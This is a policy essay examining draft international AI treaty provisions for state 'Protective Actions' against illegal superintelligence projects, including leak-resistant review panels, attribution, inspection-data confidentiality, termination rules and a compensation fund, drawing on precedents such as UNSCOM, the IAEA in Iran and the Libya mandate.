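The obvious objection is that the panel may leak, and this fear is better founded than it was in Washington because the panellists would come from other countries. A violator that was warned could disconnect its systems and look for the spy. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking, a panel of three leaks about 6% of the time and a council of fifteen about 26%. But if one of the three is loyal to the target and leaks half the time, the panel leaks about 52% of the time. Keeping the target's friends off the panel therefore matters more than keeping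 it small.

Choosing panel members for each case would reveal the target, since anyone could see whose allies were missing. The parties could instead appoint several standing panels, including one with nobody from the United States or its allies and another with nobody from China or its closest partners. All the panels would meet every week, even when they had no business. A panel without the target's allies might be too lenient toward the attacker, so most of its members should come from countries allied with neither side. Some governments would still refuse to trust a panel with their best intelligence. They could act openly, or act in secret without being covered by the promise not to retaliate.

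The sealed record would contain the authorisation, the evidence and later the results. The Council would open it after, say, two years. A state might object that this would expose its sources, so methods and informants' names should go in a separate part that stays closed for longer. An incomplete or false record is a bigger danger. Poindexter could destroy the December finding because the White House had kept it to itself, so the panel should receive a copy of the record before the operation begins. Waiting to open the record could also hinder prosecution. The Independent Counsel found much of the best evidence of a cover-up only in the last year of his active investigation, too late for most prosecutions.

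The named official should be a head of government or a minister who could have refused, because governments will otherwise name someone expendable. North testified that the CIA's director had proposed a "fall guy" plan, in which North and if necessary Poindexter would take the blame. Leaders will object that a signature makes the operation harder to deny, and that denial sometimes keeps the peace, as it may have done in Syria. Keeping the name in the sealed record partly answers this objection. An international panel couldn't imprison the official, but having a name on record would make it harder for the government to blame a rogue agency.

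A list of forbidden targets is useful because outsiders cannot judge a secret operation while it is going on. Besides people and nuclear power stations, the list should cover hospitals, emergency services, early-warning systems for nuclear attack, and software updates for the general public. A violator might respond by running its AI project on the same network as a hospital, so the list should protect the hospital's services, not everything connected to them. Enforcers could then still interrupt the training run, but only by a method that left the hospital working.

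### Telling sabotage from ordinary hacking

A review body needs a way to distinguish Protective Actions from attacks on AI companies by criminals or foreign spies, and from training runs that fail by accident. Motive is a poor test because any hacker can claim a protective motive. A better test is whether the state registered the operation before it began.

A state could register the details of a secret operation beforehand without revealing them. It would write down the operation's target, purpose and limits, add a long random number, and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It would give only the code to the technical body. Nobody could work out the file from the code, but if the state later produced the file, anyone could check that the two matched. This would stop the state from inventing a better justification afterwards. Any sabotage without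 a matching code would count as ordinary hostile hacking. This design is also the author's own suggestion.

A state might cheat by registering several versions and later revealing only the most flattering one, so it would have to open all its files eventually. The timing of a code might also warn the target, so every party could submit one each week, usually for a blank file. The method does not help with a state that registers no operation and denies everything. In that case, investigators have to find the culprit themselves.

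Investigators of a cyberattack would look at the code, the servers it used and any intelligence from informants. Attackers can fake some of this evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Investigation also takes time. The NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following February. A victim that retaliated within days could easily hit the wrong country, so the treaty should require the same "fully conclusive" evidence for retaliation as for a strike.

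UN work on state conduct in cyberspace has produced some agreement. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under one norm, a government should consider all the relevant information before blaming another state, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The experts also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations. Since 2024 a UN directory has listed officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, and an AI treaty could use it at once. In July 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace.

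But the norms don't give anyone the job of investigating an attack or naming the culprit. One of them may conflict with Article XII. Under that norm, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure by cyber means in breach of international law, and each government decides what counts as critical. Britain classed its data centres as critical in 2024. A violator could do the same for its AI project, so the treaty should specify that the label doesn't protect an illegal training run.

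The chemical weapons inspectorate shows that an international body can assign blame. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The AI treaty's technical body could have a similar mandate, although malware would be harder to investigate because it rarely leaves evidence as distinctive as a chemical sample.

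The investigators would need the victim's computer logs, which would also show what the victim had been training. An innocent company has good reason to hand them over, while one that was breaking the treaty may prefer to keep quiet about the sabotage. A request for an investigation is therefore some evidence of innocence. But an innocent company may still hesitate, because another attacker could use the logs to find weaknesses in its defences.

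## Keeping inspection data from being used for attacks

Besides computer logs, inspectors collect a lot of information that would help someone plan an attack. Under Article V of the November draft, each state's chip register lists the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster and how they are connected. States also agree the route of international transfers with the technical body, so it knows when a shipment will be on the road. Inspectors at a site see where the power comes in and where the guards stand. Under Article IX, they can also interview researchers and keep track of where those researchers work.

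The drafters, Scher and colleagues, see some of this as an advantage because chips gathered in a few places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, and because a credible threat of attack strengthens deterrence. But innocent states have to hand over the same information as violators.

### Who would see the data

Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it "receives or generates" and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. Those two governments are also the best equipped to attack. A third country would give them a detailed description of its data centres and have no right to see theirs.

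The rule also weakens other protections in the draft. Inspectors may pass to the Executive Council only what is "pertinent to the Agreement", but the Council's two founding members would get the full inspection results from the technical body. The technical body may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when "strictly necessary", but if a Chinese or American engineer told it about a secret data centre in their own country, it would apparently have to give the engineer's name to that country's government. The final text should make the confidentiality rules override the duty to share.

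### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. But it had no spies or satellites of its own, and many of its inspectors were experts on loan from governments. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) said the inspectors' success had "always depended on intelligence", such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph.

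By 1996 UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq was hiding what remained, and it suspected the security forces that also protected Saddam Hussein. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried commercial equipment that captured these forces' coded radio messages, and that the intercepts were hand-carried to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. In 1998 an American device replaced this equipment. *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, in The Irish Times, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the device sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which relayed only some of it back to UNSCOM.

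UNSCOM knew about those intercepts, but Gellman (1999) revealed that for three years American intelligence services had also placed agents and equipment in its teams without its knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* adds that the services used equipment that had been installed in 1996 to handle images from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras.

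American officials had admitted in January 1999 that the United States received intelligence from the inspectors, but they called it a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). After Gellman's article, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

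That defence may be honest about the radio intercepts, but it doesn't help much, because a message about a guard unit's movements could help inspectors find a hidden missile or help a bomber find Saddam. Time reported the suggestion that spies had used UNSCOM to collect "lethal targeting intelligence" about him.

The bombing took place before these reports appeared. Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors in the autumn of 1998 and then promised to resume. On 15 December, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. He withdrew his staff the next day, and that night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four nights of air and missile strikes on about 100 targets. Only about a dozen were sites for making weapons or missiles, while about half were command posts, security services and guard units, including the kind of unit whose messages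 the inspectors had recorded. The choice of targets doesn't prove that military planners used the recordings, since they had many other sources. But Iraq had good reason to suspect that they did, and it never let UNSCOM back in.

Desert Fox damaged some of Iraq's military sites, but Iraq then had no UN weapons inspections for almost four years, except for limited IAEA checks on declared nuclear material. American intelligence agencies lost one of their best sources and relied more on defectors, which contributed to their mistakes in 2002.

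### What UNMOVIC changed

In 1999 a UN panel recommended that the inspectorate use UN employees wherever possible and monitor Iraq only to fulfil Security Council resolutions. That December the Council replaced the inspectorate, UNSCOM, with UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil sales, and the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them inspection data in return.

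These changes didn't persuade Iraq to let inspectors in. It admitted UNMOVIC only in late 2002, under threat of war. No comparable spying scandal emerged from the inspections before the invasion, but they lasted only a few months, which is little time to test the changes.

If intelligence flows only to the inspectors, a government that gives them a tip never learns what they found at the site. It can't tell whether its informant was reliable, and it has less reason to offer another tip. The technical body could reduce this problem by telling the government only whether the tip was right.

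### Iran and the IAEA

Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA, though with much weaker evidence. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran's parliament accused the agency of siding with Israel and the United States, according to Dnevni avaz's *Grosi tvrdi*. Iranian state media also published documents that they said showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later killed, but no independent evidence has confirmed this. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

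However, an inspectorate can be useful to an attacker even without a spy in its ranks. In its regular reports, the IAEA had already told every government on its board, including the US government, how much enriched uranium Iran held and what its main plants were doing.

The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it, according to TASS's *Iran continues assessing impact of strikes on nuclear sites*. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo to resume inspections at all declared sites, including the bombed ones, Iran International reported. European governments then restored UN sanctions, and in November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium "without delay". Iran said the resolution had nullified the Cairo deal.

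Inspectors continued to visit some undamaged sites until February 2026, when the new war stopped them. In June, Grossi called the channel of communication with Iran "broken", according to Geo News' *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026). Later that month he predicted that inspections would resume, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that this depended on a final agreement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By mid-November inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

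Gharibabadi then claimed that the agency probably wanted to see the bombed sites to judge how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He offered no evidence for this. But an attacker does need to know what survived, and an inspector who reports that an underground hall is intact shows the attacker where to aim next. President Trump has repeatedly said he is considering more strikes, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board that inspection data could assist such strikes. Iran would therefore judge each request separately and reconsider which inspectors it admitted, according to the Hezbollah-linked Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack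 Threats*.

The agency accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation". In its November report, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, it proposed "incremental steps" back to normal inspections. But it called its lack of access a serious concern, because it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material.

Other governments disagree about whether a threatened state may keep inspectors out. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said that month that no country can suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. China and Russia said in a joint statement with Iran that full inspections could resume only once the fighting and all threats of attack had ended, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow,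 Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. The United States and China, the two founding members of the November draft's Council, therefore disagree on a question that an AI treaty would raise.

Neither position would work well in an AI treaty. Article XII puts every suspect under some threat of force, so any violator could refuse inspection if a threat were a valid excuse. But a state that has just been bombed will not show inspectors what is left if the attacker will read their report.

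Iran's atomic energy chief has asked for a protocol on inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran may be trying to delay inspections, but the idea is sensible, and the draft AI treaties have nothing like it. Such a protocol could ban attacks while inspectors were in the country and for some days afterwards, and exclude inspectors who were citizens of the states at war. It could also limit the inspectors' report to whether the chips were still there and switched off, so that the attacker got no description of the damage. A violator could use the pause to move its chips, so the ban should end if the violator obstructed the inspection.

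The danger of leaks also makes refusals harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a refusal raised a flagged site's chance of guilt from 32% to about 65%, because only 20% of innocent states refused. If fear of attack led 60% of them to refuse, a refusal would raise that chance to only about 39%. Protecting the data therefore helps the enforcers too, because it makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

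### Ways to show inspectors less

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection through "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to convince them by other means that it isn't violating the treaty.

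Covering the guard posts and power controls in a data centre would hide little that inspectors need, but logging off the computers would ruin the inspection, because most of the evidence is on them. Inspecting only some of the halls makes the result less certain by an amount that negotiators can calculate. If an illegal run occupies two of ten halls, inspectors who pick four at random miss both a third of the time, and inspectors who pick seven miss both about 7% of the time.

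Bargaining over access also takes time. The Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the final perimeter, while the AI drafts require access within 24 hours of the Council calling for it. To meet the 24-hour deadline, states would have to agree before any accusation what the host may keep covered during an inspection of each declared site. Undeclared sites would have no such plan, so the treaty needs a standard one for them.

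The IAEA's standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues. The agreement also lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can return to read it. Similarly, the November draft bars inspectors of training runs from taking data or storage devices out of the facility.

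If the files stay on the site, analysts elsewhere can't compare them with files from other countries, and inspectors have to travel back to answer each new question. The host might also alter a file between visits, though inspectors could detect that by keeping the file's hash.

An AI treaty could employ its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did. An employee could still spy for a government, but would have less reason to if that government didn't control their salary and next job. Recruitment would be slow, though, and the November draft requires states to move their chips into declared facilities within 120 days. AI companies also pay experts far more than the UN does, but the treaty would end much of the work those experts now do. Scher and colleagues expect some of them to lose their jobs, and some of those would make good inspectors. Experts lent by governments could fill the gap for the first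 year if each team included several nationalities and nobody inspected a rival of their own government.

Measuring equipment can reveal even less if it displays only the answer to an agreed question. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed detectors that could test whether a sealed container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A green or red light showed the result, and the detailed measurements, which might have revealed a warhead's design, stayed inside the machine. The three never put the system into routine use.

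A similar device could read a cluster's records and show only whether a training run had passed 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would have to fix the question in advance, because an inspector who kept changing the threshold could work out the size of the run almost exactly. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The device would also miss any violation its designers hadn't thought of, and it couldn't count chips the host had never connected to it.

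The host would also fear that the device contained a hidden transmitter, with good reason after what happened to UNSCOM's camera system, and the inspectors would fear that it had been built to show green whatever the chips were doing. One solution is to make many identical devices and let each side take apart a random sample before they install the rest. That would take time, and the technology for chips isn't ready. The November draft therefore begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access, so the leaks would be worst in the treaty's first years.

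### The case for sharing raw data

Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for giving the United States and China all the inspection data. They believe that both countries will insist on verification based on their own analysis. Each would be giving up a technology that it thinks might decide its future, and would be unlikely to do so on an international official's word that the other was complying. Two separate analyses may also catch something that the technical body missed or that a corrupt official concealed.

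Under the INF and START treaties, American and Soviet inspectors collected the evidence themselves. A classified agreement accompanying START I also had the two countries exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons, which would help an attacker target them. But both countries had missiles on submarines that the other couldn't find, so neither could use the diagrams to disarm its rival. The United States and China could probably accept a similar exchange about data centres, since each could retaliate for an attack. A country without nuclear weapons would lack that deterrent, and under the November draft it would receive nothing in exchange.

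Daley explains that a perfect compromise is unlikely because access that reassures one state also reveals the other state's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in a later crisis. Hiding those weaknesses leaves the first state less certain that the other is complying. Better AI makes this worse because analysts can infer more from the same records. The log of electricity use that an inspector needs to spot a training run might also reveal when the backup generators are out of service.

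Still, the information that best proves a violation is often different from the information that best guides a missile, so the treaty could treat them differently:

| Information | Use to inspectors | Use to an attacker | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | High | Low | All Council members |
| Total computation in each run | High | Low | All Council members |
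| Location of a declared site | High | High, but satellites can find large sites anyway | All Council members |
| Floor plans, power supply and security | Moderate | High | Inspectors, on the site |
| Training code and models | High | Low for a strike, but high for a thief | Inspectors, on the site |
| Names of staff and informants | Moderate | High | A few employees of the technical body |

American and Chinese analysts could still check the raw data behind any finding, but only at the site or in a secure room at the technical body, and without making copies. Staff would remove informants' names first. This would be slower than receiving everything automatically, perhaps by a day or two for each disputed site, which is acceptable if the dangerous run needs months. An analyst could still remember where the generators are, but the technical body could record who read which file and when. If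 a missile later hit the generators, a reviewer would know from that record whom to question.

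## Reviewing, ending and compensating for an action

Under Article XII, the Executive Council would have to review every Protective Action, but it has no deadline. The acting state will normally have announced the action, and may have finished it, before the Council reports. Somebody may then have to pay for the damage, but neither draft mentions compensation.

### The letter to the Security Council

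Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and allows them to use force only until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". In theory, the Council can therefore examine an attack while it is going on and take over. But although the UN circulates the state's report, the Council rarely discusses whether the claim of self-defence is true. A permanent member that carried out the attack can also veto any resolution criticising it.

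The Osirak raid was an exception. Twelve days later, the Council condemned the raid and declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". The resolution contained no sanctions, which helped it win American support, and Israel paid nothing.

An AI treaty could automatically put every Protective Action on the Executive Council's agenda, perhaps within 48 hours of the first report, so that no member would have to offend a powerful government by asking for a meeting.

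### When the action must stop

Under paragraph 7 of Article XII, an action ends when a certificate is issued that the activities have ceased, when the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state decides to stop. The acting state can therefore stop at any time, but it has no right to continue after a certificate is issued, even if it disagrees with it.

| Disagreement | Result under paragraph 7 | Problem |
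|---|---|---|
| Inspectors certify that training has ceased, but the acting state expects it to resume | The action must end | A violator can pause to get the certificate and restart later |
| The target destroys its chips but keeps a copy of the model | The action must end, on a literal reading | The target can run the copy on a few chips from elsewhere |
| The acting state is satisfied, but the inspectors are not | The action must end | Another party may start its own |
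| Inspectors can't enter, and the acting state is not satisfied | The action continues | Nobody else can end it |

Paragraph 5 makes this less clear, because it requires an action to cease once someone verifies that "the threat no longer exists", which is much harder to establish than a halt in training. A state that wanted to go on bombing would cite paragraph 5, while its target would cite paragraph 7. The acting state must also publish conditions for stopping and keep to them, and these might require it to stop before paragraph 7 does. The drafters should specify that paragraph 7 prevails over paragraph 5, and that the published conditions can add reasons to stop but not remove any.

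Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, a Council member could probably prevent certification altogether, because each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States were bombing a site in a third country and the technical body certified that training there had ceased, the United States could veto the certificate that obliged it to stop. If the Council issued the certificate instead, it would probably need consensus, so the United States could still block it. Under the September draft, the acting state could vote against a certificate, but the other members could outvote it.

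A better clause would distinguish pausing an action from ending it. The acting state would suspend its action once the target let inspectors in. The technical body would then have, say, ten days to seal the chips and confirm that the training run had stopped. If the target obstructed the inspectors, the Council could allow the action to resume. The certificate should cover only the chips and the training run, because nobody can prove that no copy of a model exists anywhere, and an action that required such proof before ending would never end.

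These rules matter for actions that continue over time, such as a blockade, a bombing campaign, soldiers in a data centre or malware in its network. They hardly affect a missile strike, which is over in minutes. Ending a continuing action should include withdrawing any soldiers, disabling any malware and starting to return any chips the owner is entitled to get back.

### What the Council would examine

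The Council reviews each action for compliance with all of Article XII, but paragraph 9 provides for consequences only if the action was "not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted". A state that never published its statement, or continued its action after a certificate, would have broken the article without failing any of those tests. Another party could still raise the matter under Article XI, which covers misuse of Protective Actions, but the simplest remedy is to extend paragraph 9 to any breach of Article XII.

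In the earlier example, a training run on 100,000 H100s takes 145 days. If a state destroyed the data centre on day 100, the violator would still have needed 45 days to finish, and the treaty's explanation, inspection and voting procedure takes about 11.5. The strike would therefore have been unnecessary unless the state had good reason to think the danger was closer. Proportionality would depend on how many people the strike hurt and how much it reduced the danger. Targeting would depend on whether the state hit the right building, and whether its missiles also hit a substation that supplied a hospital.

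The Council should judge all of this by what the acting state knew, or could have found out, when it attacked. Otherwise a reckless state would escape criticism if it happened to be right, and a careful one would be condemned for an honest mistake. The Council will therefore need records from before the attack, which the drafts don't require anyone to keep.

The November draft doesn't make clear whether its Council could find against one of its own members. "All proactive Executive Council decisions" require consensus, but the draft doesn't define "proactive". If a finding that an attack was unnecessary counts as proactive, either the United States or China can block a finding against itself. It may not count, because the draft says that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", and a finding about a past attack changes no rule. But the draft provides no other way to vote,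 and if the attacker votes no and the other member votes yes, the result is a tie. Sanctions are much more clearly proactive, so the attacker could probably block them even if it couldn't block a finding.

The September draft avoids this deadlock because a majority of the 15-member council decides. Article III of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies does not stop the acting state from voting on its own case, but its one vote would rarely change the outcome.

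An adverse finding would be useful even without a penalty, because it would free other parties to impose sanctions on the attacker. The promise not to retaliate covers only measured actions that meet the article's requirements. Other parties could not lawfully bomb the attacker in return, since self-defence does not extend to punishing an attack that is over.

### Remedies for a different offence

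If an action fails the review, the Council can use the four remedies in Article XI, which are meant for states that break the AI rules. Putting more inspectors in the attacker's data centres would do nothing for the victims. Losing some chips would hurt the attacker, but it has no connection with the damage the action caused. A Protective Action requires evidence that the attacker has an ASI project, and it may not have one. Sanctions are the only remedy that fits, but the attacker may be too large for them to matter.

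None of the four listed actions is compensation. The list is not exhaustive, but it gives examples of actions "to prevent dangerous AI activities or reprimand" the offender, and an order to compensate an innocent company would do neither.

General international law obliges a state to repair the damage from a wrongful act. However, Article XII requires only credible evidence, which can be false. A state that destroys an innocent data centre by reasonable mistake may have complied with the treaty, and could argue that it committed no wrongful act and owes nothing. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leave open whether a state must pay for losses when it has a valid excuse. The data centre's owner therefore needs the same right to compensation without proof of fault that the owner of a wrongly boarded ship has.

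A court could settle such claims. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, models part of its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree. Article XI of the AI drafts doesn't mention the Court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so it could hear a case between them only if both consented, in the AI treaty or afterwards.

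### What victims have received

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by, among other things, arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. It ordered the United States to pay reparations, with the amount to be settled later. The United States had already withdrawn from the case. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the claim before the Court had set the amount.

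Iran also received nothing in *Oil Platforms*, although the Court rejected the American claim of self-defence. The Court could rule only on breaches of a 1955 treaty that protected commerce between the two countries. It found none, because some of the platforms were under repair when American forces attacked them, and an American embargo had stopped the oil trade before the later attacks. If an AI treaty refers disputes to the Court, the clause that does so should cover attacks made to enforce the treaty as well as the rules on AI.

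*Congo v. Uganda* did lead to payment, but slowly. Congo sued in 1999, and in 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda had unlawfully occupied part of the country. The Court left the two governments to negotiate compensation. According to TRT World's *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*, Congo returned to the Court in 2015 because the talks had stalled, and eventually claimed more than $11 billion. In February 2022 the Court awarded $325 million, about 3% of the claim. The Court's *The Court fixes the amounts of compensation due* (2022) divides the award into $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, payable in five yearly instalments with 6% interest on late payments.

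Lack of evidence explains much of the gap. TRT World's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DRC $325M in war damages* reports that Congo blamed Uganda for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the Court accepted only 10,000 to 15,000. Even if the whole $225 million had been for deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death. The Court also refused to compensate Congo for damage to its wider economy because Congo had not shown a clear link to Uganda's actions. Customers of a bombed data centre would face the same difficulty. A shop that lost a week's sales because its payment service failed would have to trace the failure to that data centre. The treaty should therefore list in advance which indirect losses count.

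The sum is also small by AI standards, only slightly more than the price of 10,000 H100s. A court that used the same approach to compensate people but valued chips at market prices might award more for one data centre than for a five-year war.

Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong", but by June 2026 it had paid four of the five instalments, or $260 million, according to KT Press' *Congo's $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026). The last was due on 1 September. Much less has reached the victims. KT Press reports that a court convicted a former justice minister in connection with the theft of nearly $20 million. KT Press is a Rwandan outlet, and Rwanda and Congo are bitter rivals, but *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026), from the website JusticeInfo, also describes accusations of massive embezzlement at the Congolese fund that receives the money. Sengenya's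 *FRIVAO* (2026) found that some projects meant to benefit whole communities in the city of Kisangani lost their money to theft or had no real effect. In September the Congolese government announced another $120 million for such projects, split equally among four provinces, according to Radio Okapi's *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026).

The United States and China settled claims over a mistaken attack much faster, without a court. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed faulty maps, but China rejected that explanation. By the end of the year, the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American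 diplomatic property. So a government may accept compensation for an attack even if it rejects the other's account of it, at least when both want to repair relations.

### Suspending Syria's rights

A treaty body can also suspend an offender's membership rights. In July 2020, after investigators from the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, the organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria didn't comply. In April 2021 the conference of all members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. Syria remained bound by the Convention and still had to admit inspectors.

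The decision came four years after the attacks, and Syria had still not made a complete declaration when its government fell in December 2024. The penalty was mild, but no single country could veto it, and Syria's allies lost the vote. The test-ban treaty would allow a similar penalty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a state that failed to correct a violation could lose, among other things, its share of the monitoring network's data.

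An AI treaty could likewise suspend some rights of a state that misused a Protective Action. The most valuable right to suspend would be access to inspection data, particularly if the state had used that data to choose its targets. But losing the data would leave the state less certain that its rivals were complying, which could make another mistaken attack more likely, so suspending its vote on the Council is safer.

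### How the Libya mandate grew

Reviewing an action only after it ends gives the acting state time to change the action's purpose. On 17 March 2011 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which let states use "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

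Air strikes began two days later and probably saved the rebel city of Benghazi from an assault. Within a month, the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power. France gave weapons to the rebels. The bombing lasted until the end of October, eleven days after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

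The three governments justified this by arguing that civilians would not be safe under Gaddafi. The same argument can be made about AI, because a government that wants ASI may start again after each strike, and removing it can look like the only lasting protection. Article XII forbids using a Protective Action as a "pretext" for regime change, but a state that sincerely thought regime change was necessary to prevent ASI could deny that this was a pretext. The clause should forbid regime change as a goal, whatever the reason.

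Resolution 1973 also had no expiry date, so ending the mandate early would have required a new resolution, which any of the three governments could have vetoed. Russia and China felt misled. In October 2011 they vetoed a resolution on Syria, even though it did not authorise force, and Russia cited Libya as one reason. Stretching one mandate can therefore make the next harder to get, even where the case for it is strong.

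In November 2011 Brazil proposed principles it called "responsibility while protecting". Under these principles, states should exhaust peaceful means before using force, keep to the letter and spirit of their mandate, and never cause more harm than they were authorised to prevent. The Security Council should also monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions. Western governments objected that a strict sequence of peaceful steps could delay help until too late, and some feared that the Council would try to manage military operations. Brazil softened its demand that peaceful means be exhausted first, and later stopped promoting the idea.

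The proposal to monitor the operation while it is under way is worth keeping. Under an AI treaty, the acting state could brief the Executive Council every week on what it had attacked, what it had achieved and why it had not yet stopped. The Council would notice early if the aim was changing, but it wouldn't choose targets.

### Terms for a stronger clause

The Libya case strengthens the argument for giving every continuing action an expiry date, such as 14 days, after which continuing would require a majority vote. Had Resolution 1973 expired after 90 days, Russia or China could have ended the bombing in June 2011 by vetoing its renewal. A great power would refuse an expiry date for fear that a rival could halt a half-finished operation, and that the target would only have to hold out until a known date. A majority vote with no veto would ease the first fear more than the second.

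The acting state and the target should also have no vote on the case. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, though members have mostly ignored the rule. In the September draft, excluding both states would leave up to 13 members, and seven votes would be a majority. A great power would object that it expects to do most of the enforcing, so its actions would be judged most often, by members that include its rivals. To reassure it, the treaty could require nine of the 13 votes for an adverse finding. The November draft's council has only two members, so it would need more before this rule could work.

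An independent panel should establish the facts before anyone votes. After the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, the European Union appointed a mission led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini. About ten months later, in September 2009, it reported that Georgia's attack on the city of Tskhinvali had started the war and was unjustified, but that much of Russia's response had gone far beyond reasonable defence. Both governments could quote the report against each other, which suggests it was independent. After an attack to enforce an AI treaty, a similar panel could examine the wreckage, chip records and satellite images, and interview the people who approved the attack. A great power would refuse such a panel because it might expose the country's spies and weapons, or give prosecutors evidence against its officers. The country could withhold secret material, but the panel should then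 treat any claim that rests on that material as unproven.

The last term is a compensation fund. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, using a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It finished paying in 2022, more than 30 years after the invasion. An AI fund would need money before an attack, because there would be no defeated state to pay the claims. If the parties' AI chips were worth $300 billion, a yearly levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million, enough to replace one wrongly destroyed cluster of 10,000 H100s. The fund would pay claimants directly and have outside auditors, so that a government could not divert the money as officials reportedly did in Congo.

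| Who suffered the loss | If the action was justified | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | The fund pays | The fund pays and recovers the money from the acting state |
| Owner of an innocent site | The fund pays, since the mistake was reasonable | The fund pays and recovers the money from the acting state |
| Owner who broke the treaty | No payment | The acting state pays only for damage beyond what was needed |

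The duty to repay would also discourage hasty attacks. If there is a 32% chance that a site with $3 billion worth of chips is violating the treaty, a state that bombs it without waiting for better evidence risks an expected bill of about $2 billion for the chips alone. At a 90% chance, the expected bill is $300 million. Neither sum will deter a government that expects extinction, but one that is only suspicious may wait for the inspectors.

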